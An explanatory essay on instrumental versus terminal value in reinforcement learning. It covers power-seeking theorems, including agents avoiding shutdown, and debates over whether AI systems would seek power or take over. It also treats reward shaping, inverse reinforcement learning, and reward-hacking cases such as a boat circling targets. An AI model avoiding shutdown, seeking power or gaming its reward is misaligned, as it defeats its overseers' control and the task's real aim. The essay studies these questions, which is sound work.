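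Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cannot be used to compare the strength of incentives. A difference in value can measure that strength, as with the key that is worth 9 or 1.71. But calculating the difference requires knowing what would happen without the key, which a causal model describes.

### Which states are useful for most ends?

The key is useful for opening the chest, while money and good health seem useful for almost any end. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some instrumental values would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals in many situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This became known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

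Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of this idea precise. They keep the states and transitions of an MDP fixed, vary the reward function, and measure how well an agent could do from each state on average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over many reward functions, each with its own R and V*. V*(s) − R(s) is the continuation value under the best policy for that reward function. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because POWER is supposed to measure control over the future, and the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum of later rewards into an average reward per step. Otherwise, POWER would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

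Suppose a robot can be in the workshop, in the garden, or off. From the workshop or the garden, it can stay, move to the other, or switch itself off. Once off, it stays off. One reward function gives 0.2 to the workshop, 0.9 to the garden and 0.4 to being off. With γ = 0.9, the best policy from the workshop is to go to the garden and stay there, so the workshop has value 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8.3. Subtracting the workshop's reward of 0.2 leaves 8.1, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ = 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, the garden's reward. The same calculation for the off state gives 0.4.

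Under any reward function, a working robot can get the highest of the three rewards at every later step, while a robot that is off can only get the reward for being off. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the highest of the three averages 3/4 and the reward for being off averages 1/2. The workshop and the garden therefore each have a POWER of 3/4, and being off has a POWER of 1/2.

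These numbers depend on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them rewarded only being off, the robot would have as much POWER off as on. To avoid relying on one choice, Turner and colleagues count the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. For example, the rewards 0, 1 and 5 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Switching off is best in the two where being off gets the 5, and staying on is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the opposite.

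Their main theorem is about agents that maximise average reward in the long run. For such an agent, what matters is where it ends up, either in one state where it stays or in a cycle that it repeats. The theorem compares two sets of these long-run outcomes under two conditions:

- Swapping some pairs of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger one.
- The remaining outcomes that could be best under some reward function share no states with either set.

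Under these conditions, most reward functions, in the counting sense, favour ending up in the larger set.

The robot illustrates the proof. Suppose a reward function makes being off better than staying in the workshop or the garden. Swapping the rewards for being off and being in the garden gives a reward function that favours staying on. Since a second swap restores the original, each reward function that favours being off has a different partner that favours staying on. Reward functions that favour being off therefore cannot be a majority.

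Turner and colleagues prove a similar result about single choices for agents that discount. The action that leaves more options open is optimal for most reward functions if two conditions hold, which they describe as hard to satisfy. Each policy produces a row of visit counts in the successor representation, and the rows available after this action must include a copy of those available after the other, again with pairs of states swapped. The agent must also have no way to reach the states that either action leads to except through those two actions.

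Shutdown is often a state the agent cannot leave. If the agent could stay in other states instead, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown in the long run. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding an immediate death, even though most of them are very different from the game's score.

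The result is stronger when more swaps are possible. Being off can be swapped with either the workshop or the garden, so two thirds of the reassignments favour staying on, rather than half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, proves a bound of this kind. In a small example from the original paper, this bound raises the minimum share of reassignments that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three quarters.

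An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to one with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. The two measures can rank actions differently because POWER averages how much reward the agent could get, while the count of reward functions depends only on which action is best for each.

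POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery in the ordinary sense. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, there are five possible final states, but two of them are reached through two actions that are hidden among an astronomical number of others. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, an agent that knows how to reach the three easy states has 3/4, and an agent that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

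### Is the result trivial?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), warns that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, its usefulness is a tautology, and we can't infer from it what anyone will do. POWER isn't quite trivial in this way, since seeking it can lead an agent away from the best action. But its definition does include the agent's ability to get whatever the reward function rewards.

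Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Gallow's warning and defends a modest version of the thesis. He uses decision trees with final outcomes instead of MDPs and assumes almost nothing about what the agent wants, except that no outcome is favoured in advance. He defines power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

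Tarsney concedes that the proofs are fairly elementary, but he thinks the results still matter. They imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. They also apply to more specific goals, such as survival and free information. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it, so survival leaves at least as many lotteries available as death would. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can ignore it.

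However, most real choices close off some options and open others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover all such cases and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up. With four, suppose one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. The two kinds of agent in his proof have opposite preferences:

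| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are expected utilities, with 1 for an outcome the agent likes and 0 for one it doesn't. Which option gives more power depends on whether the agent likes many outcomes or few. POWER can rank any two states only after someone has chosen which reward functions to average over.

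Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. He therefore thinks the thesis is more informative about an AI system with a good chance of near-total control than about one in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky.

Having his kind of power doesn't have to leave anyone else with less. If a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested, then each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

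### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*) argues that something can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In an MDP, the robbery would lead through a state with a large negative reward, which could outweigh the reward from everything the money would buy. V* includes both, so an optimal policy can forgo a means even when it would be very useful.

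Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. He replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it, so on balance it may still lean towards power. This reply depends on our ignorance, and Thorstad argues that we do know something about agents that people have trained for a purpose.

Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. So even if AI systems tend to keep their options open, it doesn't follow that they would tend to take over.

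Thorstad also objects to the argument's reliance on counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the robot had a thousand dream states instead of one off state, the highest reward would fall on one of them in 1,000 of every 1,002 reassignments, and nearly all reassignments would favour going to sleep. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents really would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the threat by offering it to them. If they wouldn't, because they would regard all the dream states as much the same, then we can't infer how they would treat shutdown from counting states either.

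The objection seems right about what the theorem can predict. The theorem is true in both models, but the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, just as the split between reward and continuation value depends on step length. Reassigning rewards also treats the dream states' rewards as unrelated, while a real agent might give all those states nearly the same reward.

Thorstad then asks why reassigned rewards should matter to an agent that already has particular values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his possible actions, most reassignments of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. The number of such reassignments would matter if he could easily have ended up with any of those values, but his upbringing made that unlikely. He expects reasonably good training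 to do the same for a capable AI system.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but the theorem doesn't establish how hard that is.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) also cautions that its results concern optimal policies in finite MDPs, while learned policies are rarely optimal and in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. It states that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and extends the theory to learned policies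 in a further chapter.

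## Can values or behaviour show what is wanted for its own sake?

The key room and the chest both have a value of 10, and nothing in the number shows that most of the key room's value comes from the chest. An observer who also knows the transitions and the agent's policy can work out the difference by turning the Bellman equation around:

R(s) = V(s) − γ·E[V(next state)]

For the key room, this gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. For the chest, which leads only to the end, it gives 10 − 0 = 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that if reward depends only on the state, the values under a known policy determine the reward function completely. The observer needs the right transitions, because someone who wrongly believed that the episode ends in the key room would compute a reward of 10 for it.

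Observers rarely see an agent's values, though. They usually see only what it does, and that tells them much less about its ends.

### The shaping theorem

Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and call it a potential. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, add this to its reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this addition, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged. Designers use it to speed up learning, with Φ as a rough guess of how close each state is to the goal. A bad guess may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

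To prove the theorem, follow the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens with every later state, so after n steps only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the process never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and the first term vanishes. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. For every policy, the new values are therefore

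V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The value of a state and the value of each action in it fall by the same amount, so every action keeps its advantage and the best policies stay the best. Because the proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, the result holds in any environment with the same states and discount factor.

If an episode stops after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, and it can be larger for some paths than for others. The theorem therefore also requires Φ to be zero in every state that ends an episode, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states for tasks with finite episodes.

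Adding 2 to the reward of every room, which earlier made the agent wait in the hall forever, breaks this condition. This is shaping with Φ = −20 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2, but Φ should be 0 at the end of the episode. The mistake takes 0.729 × 20 = 14.58 off the value of going on, which leaves 9 + 20 − 14.58 = 14.42, while waiting forever is worth 0 + 20 = 20.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, makes a worse policy look best in some MDP. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, sets herself the goal of beating the previous day's time. If getting slower doesn't count against her, her best plan is to slow down and improve again, over and over. The term −Φ(s)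 prevents this by making lost speed reduce her reward.

### Distant ends or immediate rewards

Now let Φ be V* itself, which is 9 in the hall, 10 in the key room, 10 at the chest and 0 at the end:

| Step | Old reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Hall to key room | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Key room to chest | 1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
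| Chest to end | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Every step on the best path now earns 0, and waiting in the hall earns −0.9. The new value of every state is V* − V* = 0. The same happens in any MDP, because the expected new reward for an action is R(s) + γE[V*(next state)] − V*(s), which is the action's advantage.

With the old rewards, the agent leaves the hall to reach a chest two steps away. With the new ones, it leaves because standing still is penalised, not because of the key or the chest. It doesn't have to look ahead, since the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, although the hall is purely a means under the old rewards and nothing is a means under the new ones.

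Many other reward functions produce the same behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and any choice of value function, exactly one reward function for states and actions produces both. For example, if we set the values of the hall and the key room to 0 and the value of the chest to −10, the rewards that fit are −0.9 for waiting, 0 for entering the key room, 9 for walking from there to the chest, and −10 for being at the chest. This agent is rewarded for approaching the chest and penalised for being there, but it makes the same choices as the others.

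These agents may not have different ends. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence, whose form can change while its meaning stays the same. They suggest that a goal's meaning is a preference among policies, and on that view shaping changes only the goal's form. An agent that wants the chest and an agent that dislikes waiting would then have the same goal, expressed in two ways.

This seems reasonable for someone who only needs to predict the agent. But it makes the distinction between terminal and instrumental value a matter of form too, because shaping can freely move value between a state's reward and its continuation value. The two descriptions also differ on how well things went for the agent. The trip from the hall was worth 9 to it under one and 0 under the other.

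### What an observer can recover

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose that we watch a perfect agent leave the hall at once, and that we know the transitions and the discount factor. Write h, k and c for the unknown rewards of the hall, the key room and the chest. Going on is worth h + 0.9k + 0.81c, and waiting forever is worth 10h, so all we learn is that

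9h ≤ 0.9k + 0.81c

The true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 satisfy this, as do rewards of 0, 10 and 0. Three zeros also satisfy it, since an agent with no preferences might still leave the hall.

We can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In a common model, the Boltzmann-rational agent, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. With β = 1, our agent waits on 29 percent of its turns in the hall, so we can calculate that waiting lowers its expected return by 0.9. Economists have long used a similar model, called dynamic discrete choice, in which random shocks to the payoffs make people's choices vary. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard version of it is equivalent to a model from computer science in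 which the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions.

But we can't tell from the 0.9 why waiting is worse. Kang shows that two reward functions for states and actions produce the same choice frequencies exactly when they differ by shaping. He traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and to Cao and colleagues. He says behaviour reveals which actions look better than others in the same state, but not directly how much of this comes from immediate reward and how much from continuation value.

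Cao and colleagues explain the gap by counting. With n states and m actions, there are n × m rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (m − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state, which is just enough to choose a value function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general kinds of states and actions, where reward is also undetermined for steps the agent has no chance of taking.

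Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data leave open, even when there is an unlimited amount of data. For rewards that depend only on the state, in a single known environment where the agent can reach every state, some of their results are:

| What the observer knows | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| All state values, and the policy | Nothing |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Shaping |
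| The total return of every trip from the start | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start |
| Which actions a perfect agent takes | Anything that keeps the same actions best |

The rewards 0, 10 and 0 show how little we can infer from the middle rows. They give the hall a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as the true rewards do, and waiting lowers the return by 0.9 in both cases. So the choice frequencies are the same, and so is the return of every trip from the hall. Even someone who knew the exact return of each trip couldn't tell whether the agent came for the key or for the chest.

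Cao and colleagues describe the general pattern. Suppose that every step from one group of states leads into a second group, which can be reached only from the first. Adding an amount to the rewards in the first group and subtracting that amount divided by γ from those in the second then does not change behaviour. Here, the key room's reward rose by 9 and the chest's fell by 9/0.9 = 10. This works because the agent has no choice in the key room. If it could go from there to places other than the chest, we could learn something about the chest from its choice.

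### Settling the question by assumption

Researchers often add an assumption that leaves only one reward function. Economists, for example, choose an "anchor" action in each state and fix its reward in advance. Kang's example is the economist John Rust's well-known model, in which the anchor is replacing a bus engine at a cost the model specifies. Researchers can then calculate the value of each state from how often the agent takes the anchor action, and then the rewards of the other actions.

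Suppose an economist studying the building this way sets the reward to 0 for waiting in the hall and for the only available action in each of the other rooms. The calculation then gives a reward of 9 for leaving the hall and none for the key or the chest. These rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour perfectly. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction," because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. But the calculated rewards match the agent's real ends only if the anchor actions actually have the rewards the economist assigned them.

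Other assumptions can fail in the same way. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among the possible reward functions by assuming that the true one is sparse, with few nonzero rewards, or has some other simple structure. In the building, the sparsity assumption would favour rewards of 0, 10 and 0 over the true rewards of 0, 1 and 10.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains one function to represent the reward and another to represent the potential, with the aim of separating the two using the data. According to Kang, even when training succeeds completely, the data determine only the advantage of each action. He says the reward can be recovered from these advantages only if all four conditions hold: the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the agent's choices connect the states in a suitable way, and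 training reaches its exact equilibrium.

The ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues note that to find an optimal policy for the same environment, one can use any reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one. A robot that learned "10 for the key, 0 for the chest" would do just as well in this building as one that learned the true rewards. The difference matters if the building changes, or if we want to know what the agent wants for its own sake.

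### Watching the agent under other conditions

Cao and colleagues say that we need data that separate immediate rewards from preferences about the future. One source is a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor. Suppose we know that the hall has a reward of 0. Waiting there then costs

(1 − γ)V(hall) = (1 − γ)γ(k + γc)

The patient agent, with γ = 0.9, waits 29 percent of the time, which implies that waiting loses 0.9 in value, so k + 0.9c = 10. An impatient agent, with γ = 0.5, waits 18 percent of the time, which implies a loss of 1.5, so k + 0.5c = 6. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4c = 4, so the chest has a reward of 10 and the key room a reward of 1.

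Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward function are enough to recover it, up to a constant, if their discount factors or transitions differ in such a way that a certain set of linear equations has only constant solutions. This is more likely when the available actions differ more in their effects. The building by itself offers too few choices for this to hold, and our calculation worked only because we already knew the hall's reward and assumed that reward depends only on the state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives further results for two and three agents, including two agents that differ only in their discount factors.

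We also have to know the discount factors. If we wrongly believed that the patient agent's was 0.8, the same observations would give the key room a reward of about 6.6 and the chest a reward of −1.25, so the chest would look like something the agent dislikes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found this kind of problem in a small test environment with two agents. For every pair of discount factors tested, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced the agents' behaviour, and it wasn't always the true one. About 40 percent of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

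Changing the transitions provides more data, because two reward functions that fitted the old building equally well can predict different behaviour in the new one. Suppose someone adds a side door from the key room straight to the end. For an agent that came for the chest, using the door would lower its return by 9, so it almost never does. An agent that came only for the key has no reason to prefer either exit and uses the side door half the time.

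Changing the transitions can also distinguish the agent with a distant end from the one that gets its reward at once. Suppose someone installs a moving walkway in the hall, so that standing still carries the agent to the key room and walking keeps it in place. An agent that wants the chest will now stand still. An agent that gets −0.9 for standing still and 0 for walking will walk on the spot forever. An act chosen only as a means stops being worth choosing when it no longer leads to the end, but a reward for the act itself doesn't depend on where the act leads.

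This test works only if the reward depends on the action itself. Suppose instead that the agent gets −0.9 whenever it remains in the hall, whatever action it took. It will then ride the walkway to the key room, just like the agent that wants the chest, because the shaping theorem holds for any transitions. If the immediate rewards depend in this way on where each step leads, no change to the building will make the two agents behave differently, but a change of discount factor still can. With γ = 0, the agent that wants the chest wouldn't care whether it waits, while the other would still want to leave.

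Allowing reward to depend on the next state creates another difficulty. Suppose that an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and we have worked out that its average reward is 5. The agent might get 10 for red and 0 for blue, or the reverse. In a new building where the action always leads to the red room, its reward could therefore be 10 or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that data of this kind put no limit on the average reward of any action whose transitions have changed.

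An observer who can choose the environments may not need many of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give a procedure for removing ambiguity about an agent's reward function by watching the agent in environments that the observer designs. The procedure leaves only the ambiguity that comes from how one writes the reward function down, which they regard as superficial. The number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so multiplying the number of states by a thousand would add only a fixed number of environments.

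Most observers can't design environments so freely, and some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward function learned in one of them works in both, but one learned in the other may fail when the layout changes. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward function will transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even if the data don't identify the reward completely.

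All these inferences assume that we know how the agent's rewards lead to its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that simple models of this link are never quite right for people. They also report a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm with a bias towards simple explanations, learning the link and the reward together from the same data, will always find some explanations that fit the data but misdescribe what the agent wants.

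### Devaluing an outcome

Psychologists can separate means from ends experimentally by changing what an outcome is worth and observing whether the animal's attitude to the steps leading to it changes too. This is called a revaluation test, or a devaluation test if the outcome becomes less valuable.

If someone empties the chest and the agent updates its values, the key room's value falls from 10 to its own reward of 1, so the test measures terminal value directly. An agent that wanted only the key would still value the key room at 10. The agent that wanted the chest also behaves differently. Waiting in the hall now lowers its expected return by only 0.09, so if its choices are as sensitive to differences in value as before, it waits about 48 percent of the time instead of 29 percent.

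However, an agent that relies on stored values still rates the key room at 10 until it makes another trip, so at first it behaves just like an agent that wants the key for its own sake. Further trips distinguish the two agents, because the first agent's stored value for the room falls to 1, while the second's stays at 10.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson made devaluation a standard test of whether an animal acts for a goal or out of habit. In a typical experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food, then the experimenters make the food unattractive. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes one such procedure. Rats had earned food pellets and a sugar solution by pressing levers. They then got one of the two for 15 minutes, with no lever to press. Afterwards they were injected with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. On another day, they got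 the other food and a harmless salt injection. After five of these two-day cycles, half the rats had become averse to the pellets and half to the sugar.

Experimenters usually give the rats the lever again in a test without any food. If the rats got the food during the test, they could learn from experience that pressing now leads to something bad. Otherwise, they can press less only by combining what they know about the lever with what they have since learned about the food. The equivalent test in the building is what the agent does in the hall before it makes another trip.

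Dickinson's work in the 1980s suggested that the amount of training matters, since rats with little training pressed less for food they no longer wanted, while rats with a lot of training kept pressing. In 2005, the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this with two ways of computing value. One searches forward through a model of what leads to what, and the other looks up a stored value. They proposed that the brain relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. After little training, the search is more reliable, because stored values need a lot of experience to become accurate. After long training, the stored values are accurate, while the search is still prone to errors from its long calculation.

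On this explanation, a well-trained rat keeps pressing because its stored value is out of date, and we needn't suppose that it has come to want the pressing itself. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* gives some support to the idea that the stored value is out of date. After devaluation, the rats pressed the lever as much as rats whose food was still good, but they visited the food tray less. So they had learned that the food was bad, but this affected only their visits to the tray. When pressing produced the food again, devalued rats that had received only saline injections did press less, as we'd expect if experience corrected a stored value. But pressing may still have had some value of its own, since nausea could outweigh that value too.

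Later experiments have given conflicting results on how the amount of training matters. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. They then let the rats eat either the food they had worked for or ordinary lab chow for an hour, and tested them for three minutes without food. Only the rats trained for 8 days pressed less after filling up on the food they had worked for, although the rats with the least training should have been the most sensitive to devaluation.

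Other rats stayed sensitive for much longer. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed a lever for alcohol pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sugar solution, even after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Some individual rats became less sensitive over time and others more so. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that 13 rats were sensitive after one session, but that insensitivity developed quickly when the appearance of the lever signalled the start of each trial.

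So we can't tell from the amount of practice alone whether an animal is using a stored value, because the signals that prompt the action also matter and animals differ. A test of what an animal wants should therefore show separately that it has learned about the change, as the visits to the food tray did.

### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

An agent that uses a successor representation, the table of expected visits, falls between one that plans fully and one that relies on stored values. Russek and colleagues found that it adapts when a reward changes but can fail to adapt when a route changes. Experimenters can use this difference to find out how people compute value.

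*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this kind. Participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, A, B, C and D, E, F, which ended in rewards of, say, 10 and 1 respectively. They then saw shorter sequences that began with B or E. In one condition, the rewards had changed places, so B and C now led to 1 and E and F to 10. In the other, the third pictures had changed places, so B led to F and E to C, but C still brought 10 and F still brought 1. Finally, participants chose between A and D.

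D is now the better choice in both conditions. But participants hadn't seen A or D since the change, so they could work this out only by combining the old first step with the new later ones. Each way of computing value makes a different prediction:

| What the person uses | After the rewards change places | After the routes change places |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Still chooses A | Still chooses A |
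| Table of expected visits | Switches to D | Still chooses A |
| Model of each step | Switches to D | Switches to D |

After the routes change, A's row in the table still lists visits to C, so A keeps its old value. This record of what leads to what is out of date, but a person who uses the table still keeps ends separate from means, because the rewards are stored in their own list.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2017 and found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people also had trouble with policy revaluation, in which new rewards make a different choice best at a later step. A table of visits has the same weakness, since it records where the old choices led. Momennejad and colleagues described this as a "subtler, more cognitive notion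 of habit." A person with this kind of habit may know what each outcome is worth and still choose the wrong first step.

The difference between the two conditions doesn't prove that people use such a table. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a similar multi-stage task and compared them with agents simulated 1,000 times per condition. One simulated agent used a full model but had a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and only 0.3 for routes. Such an agent would also lag behind when a route changed, because it hadn't finished learning the new one. To distinguish this from a stale table, an experimenter could check whether people know the new route when they choose. If they know that B now leads to F and still choose A, slow learning can't explain their choice.

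## What happens when a means is rewarded as an end?

An agent that gets reward only when it reaches its goal may wander for a long time before it gets any. Designers therefore often add reward for useful steps along the way, but this can go wrong.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal instead of for reaching it, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances without ever arriving. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer and gets no penalty for each metre it moves away. Riding straight to the goal from 15 metres away earns 15. A loop that varies between 10 and 15 metres away earns 5 each time, so four loops earn 20, more than the direct route.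 Potential-based shaping would remove this advantage by penalising each metre lost.

The other case is the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, where players score points by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time, just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

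DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But the targets were the game's own scoring system, not something OpenAI had added to speed up learning, and the developers had assumed that a high score meant a good race. A boat that races well hits many targets, but it can finish only once per race, while the targets keep reappearing.

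### How much confusion does it take?

Both of these reward functions were crude. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) rejects the hypothesis that a reward function would do less harm if it were nearly right and gave only a little extra to states that people value as means. The hypothesis may seem plausible because the extra reward would seem to give the agent a reason to do what people wanted anyway. Van Roy bases his rejection on his work with Marklund and Infanger.

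As before, r is the true reward and r̂ the one the agent optimises in its place, while V* here is the relative value under the best policy. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some positive c, some k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. With β = 0.1, the agent's reward is nine parts true reward and one part value, and with β = 1 it is the value function itself. The numbers c and k are there because the process never ends, so rescaling all the rewards or adding a constant to them changes no preference between policies. The definition also requires that V* isn't just a rescaled copy of r.

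Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes, or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

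Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The agent then spends an average of 100 steps in the common state before leaving. A whole round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. Staying at the instrumental goal forever gives the lowest average, −1 per step.

A designer who knows that the instrumental goal is useful might give it a reward of 1 instead of −1 and leave the other rewards alone. Going round then averages 21/102, or about 0.21, while staying at the instrumental goal averages 1. An agent that maximises r̂ will therefore go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which is the worst available policy under the true reward. A reward of 0.2 at the instrumental goal, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal, would have been enough to cause this.

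To find the corresponding β, we need the relative values, and we can set the common state's value to 0. The Bellman equation for that state is then 0 = 0 − 0.186 + 0.01 × V(instrumental), which gives the instrumental goal a value of about 18.63. The terminal goal's value is higher by 1.19, at about 19.81. So although the two goals have very different rewards, −1 and 20, their values are almost the same. Mixing in a little of V* hardly changes the reward for the terminal goal, but it quickly raises the reward for the instrumental one:

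| β | Average r̂ from staying at the instrumental goal | Average r̂ from going round | True average of the policy that r̂ favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | −1 |

The favoured policy changes at a β of about 0.061. Mixing in a share β of the value adds about βM to the reward at the instrumental goal. To make staying attractive, this addition has to exceed the true penalty of 1 plus what the agent would get by going round, which is about εM per step. So β has to exceed roughly 1/M + ε, which here is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

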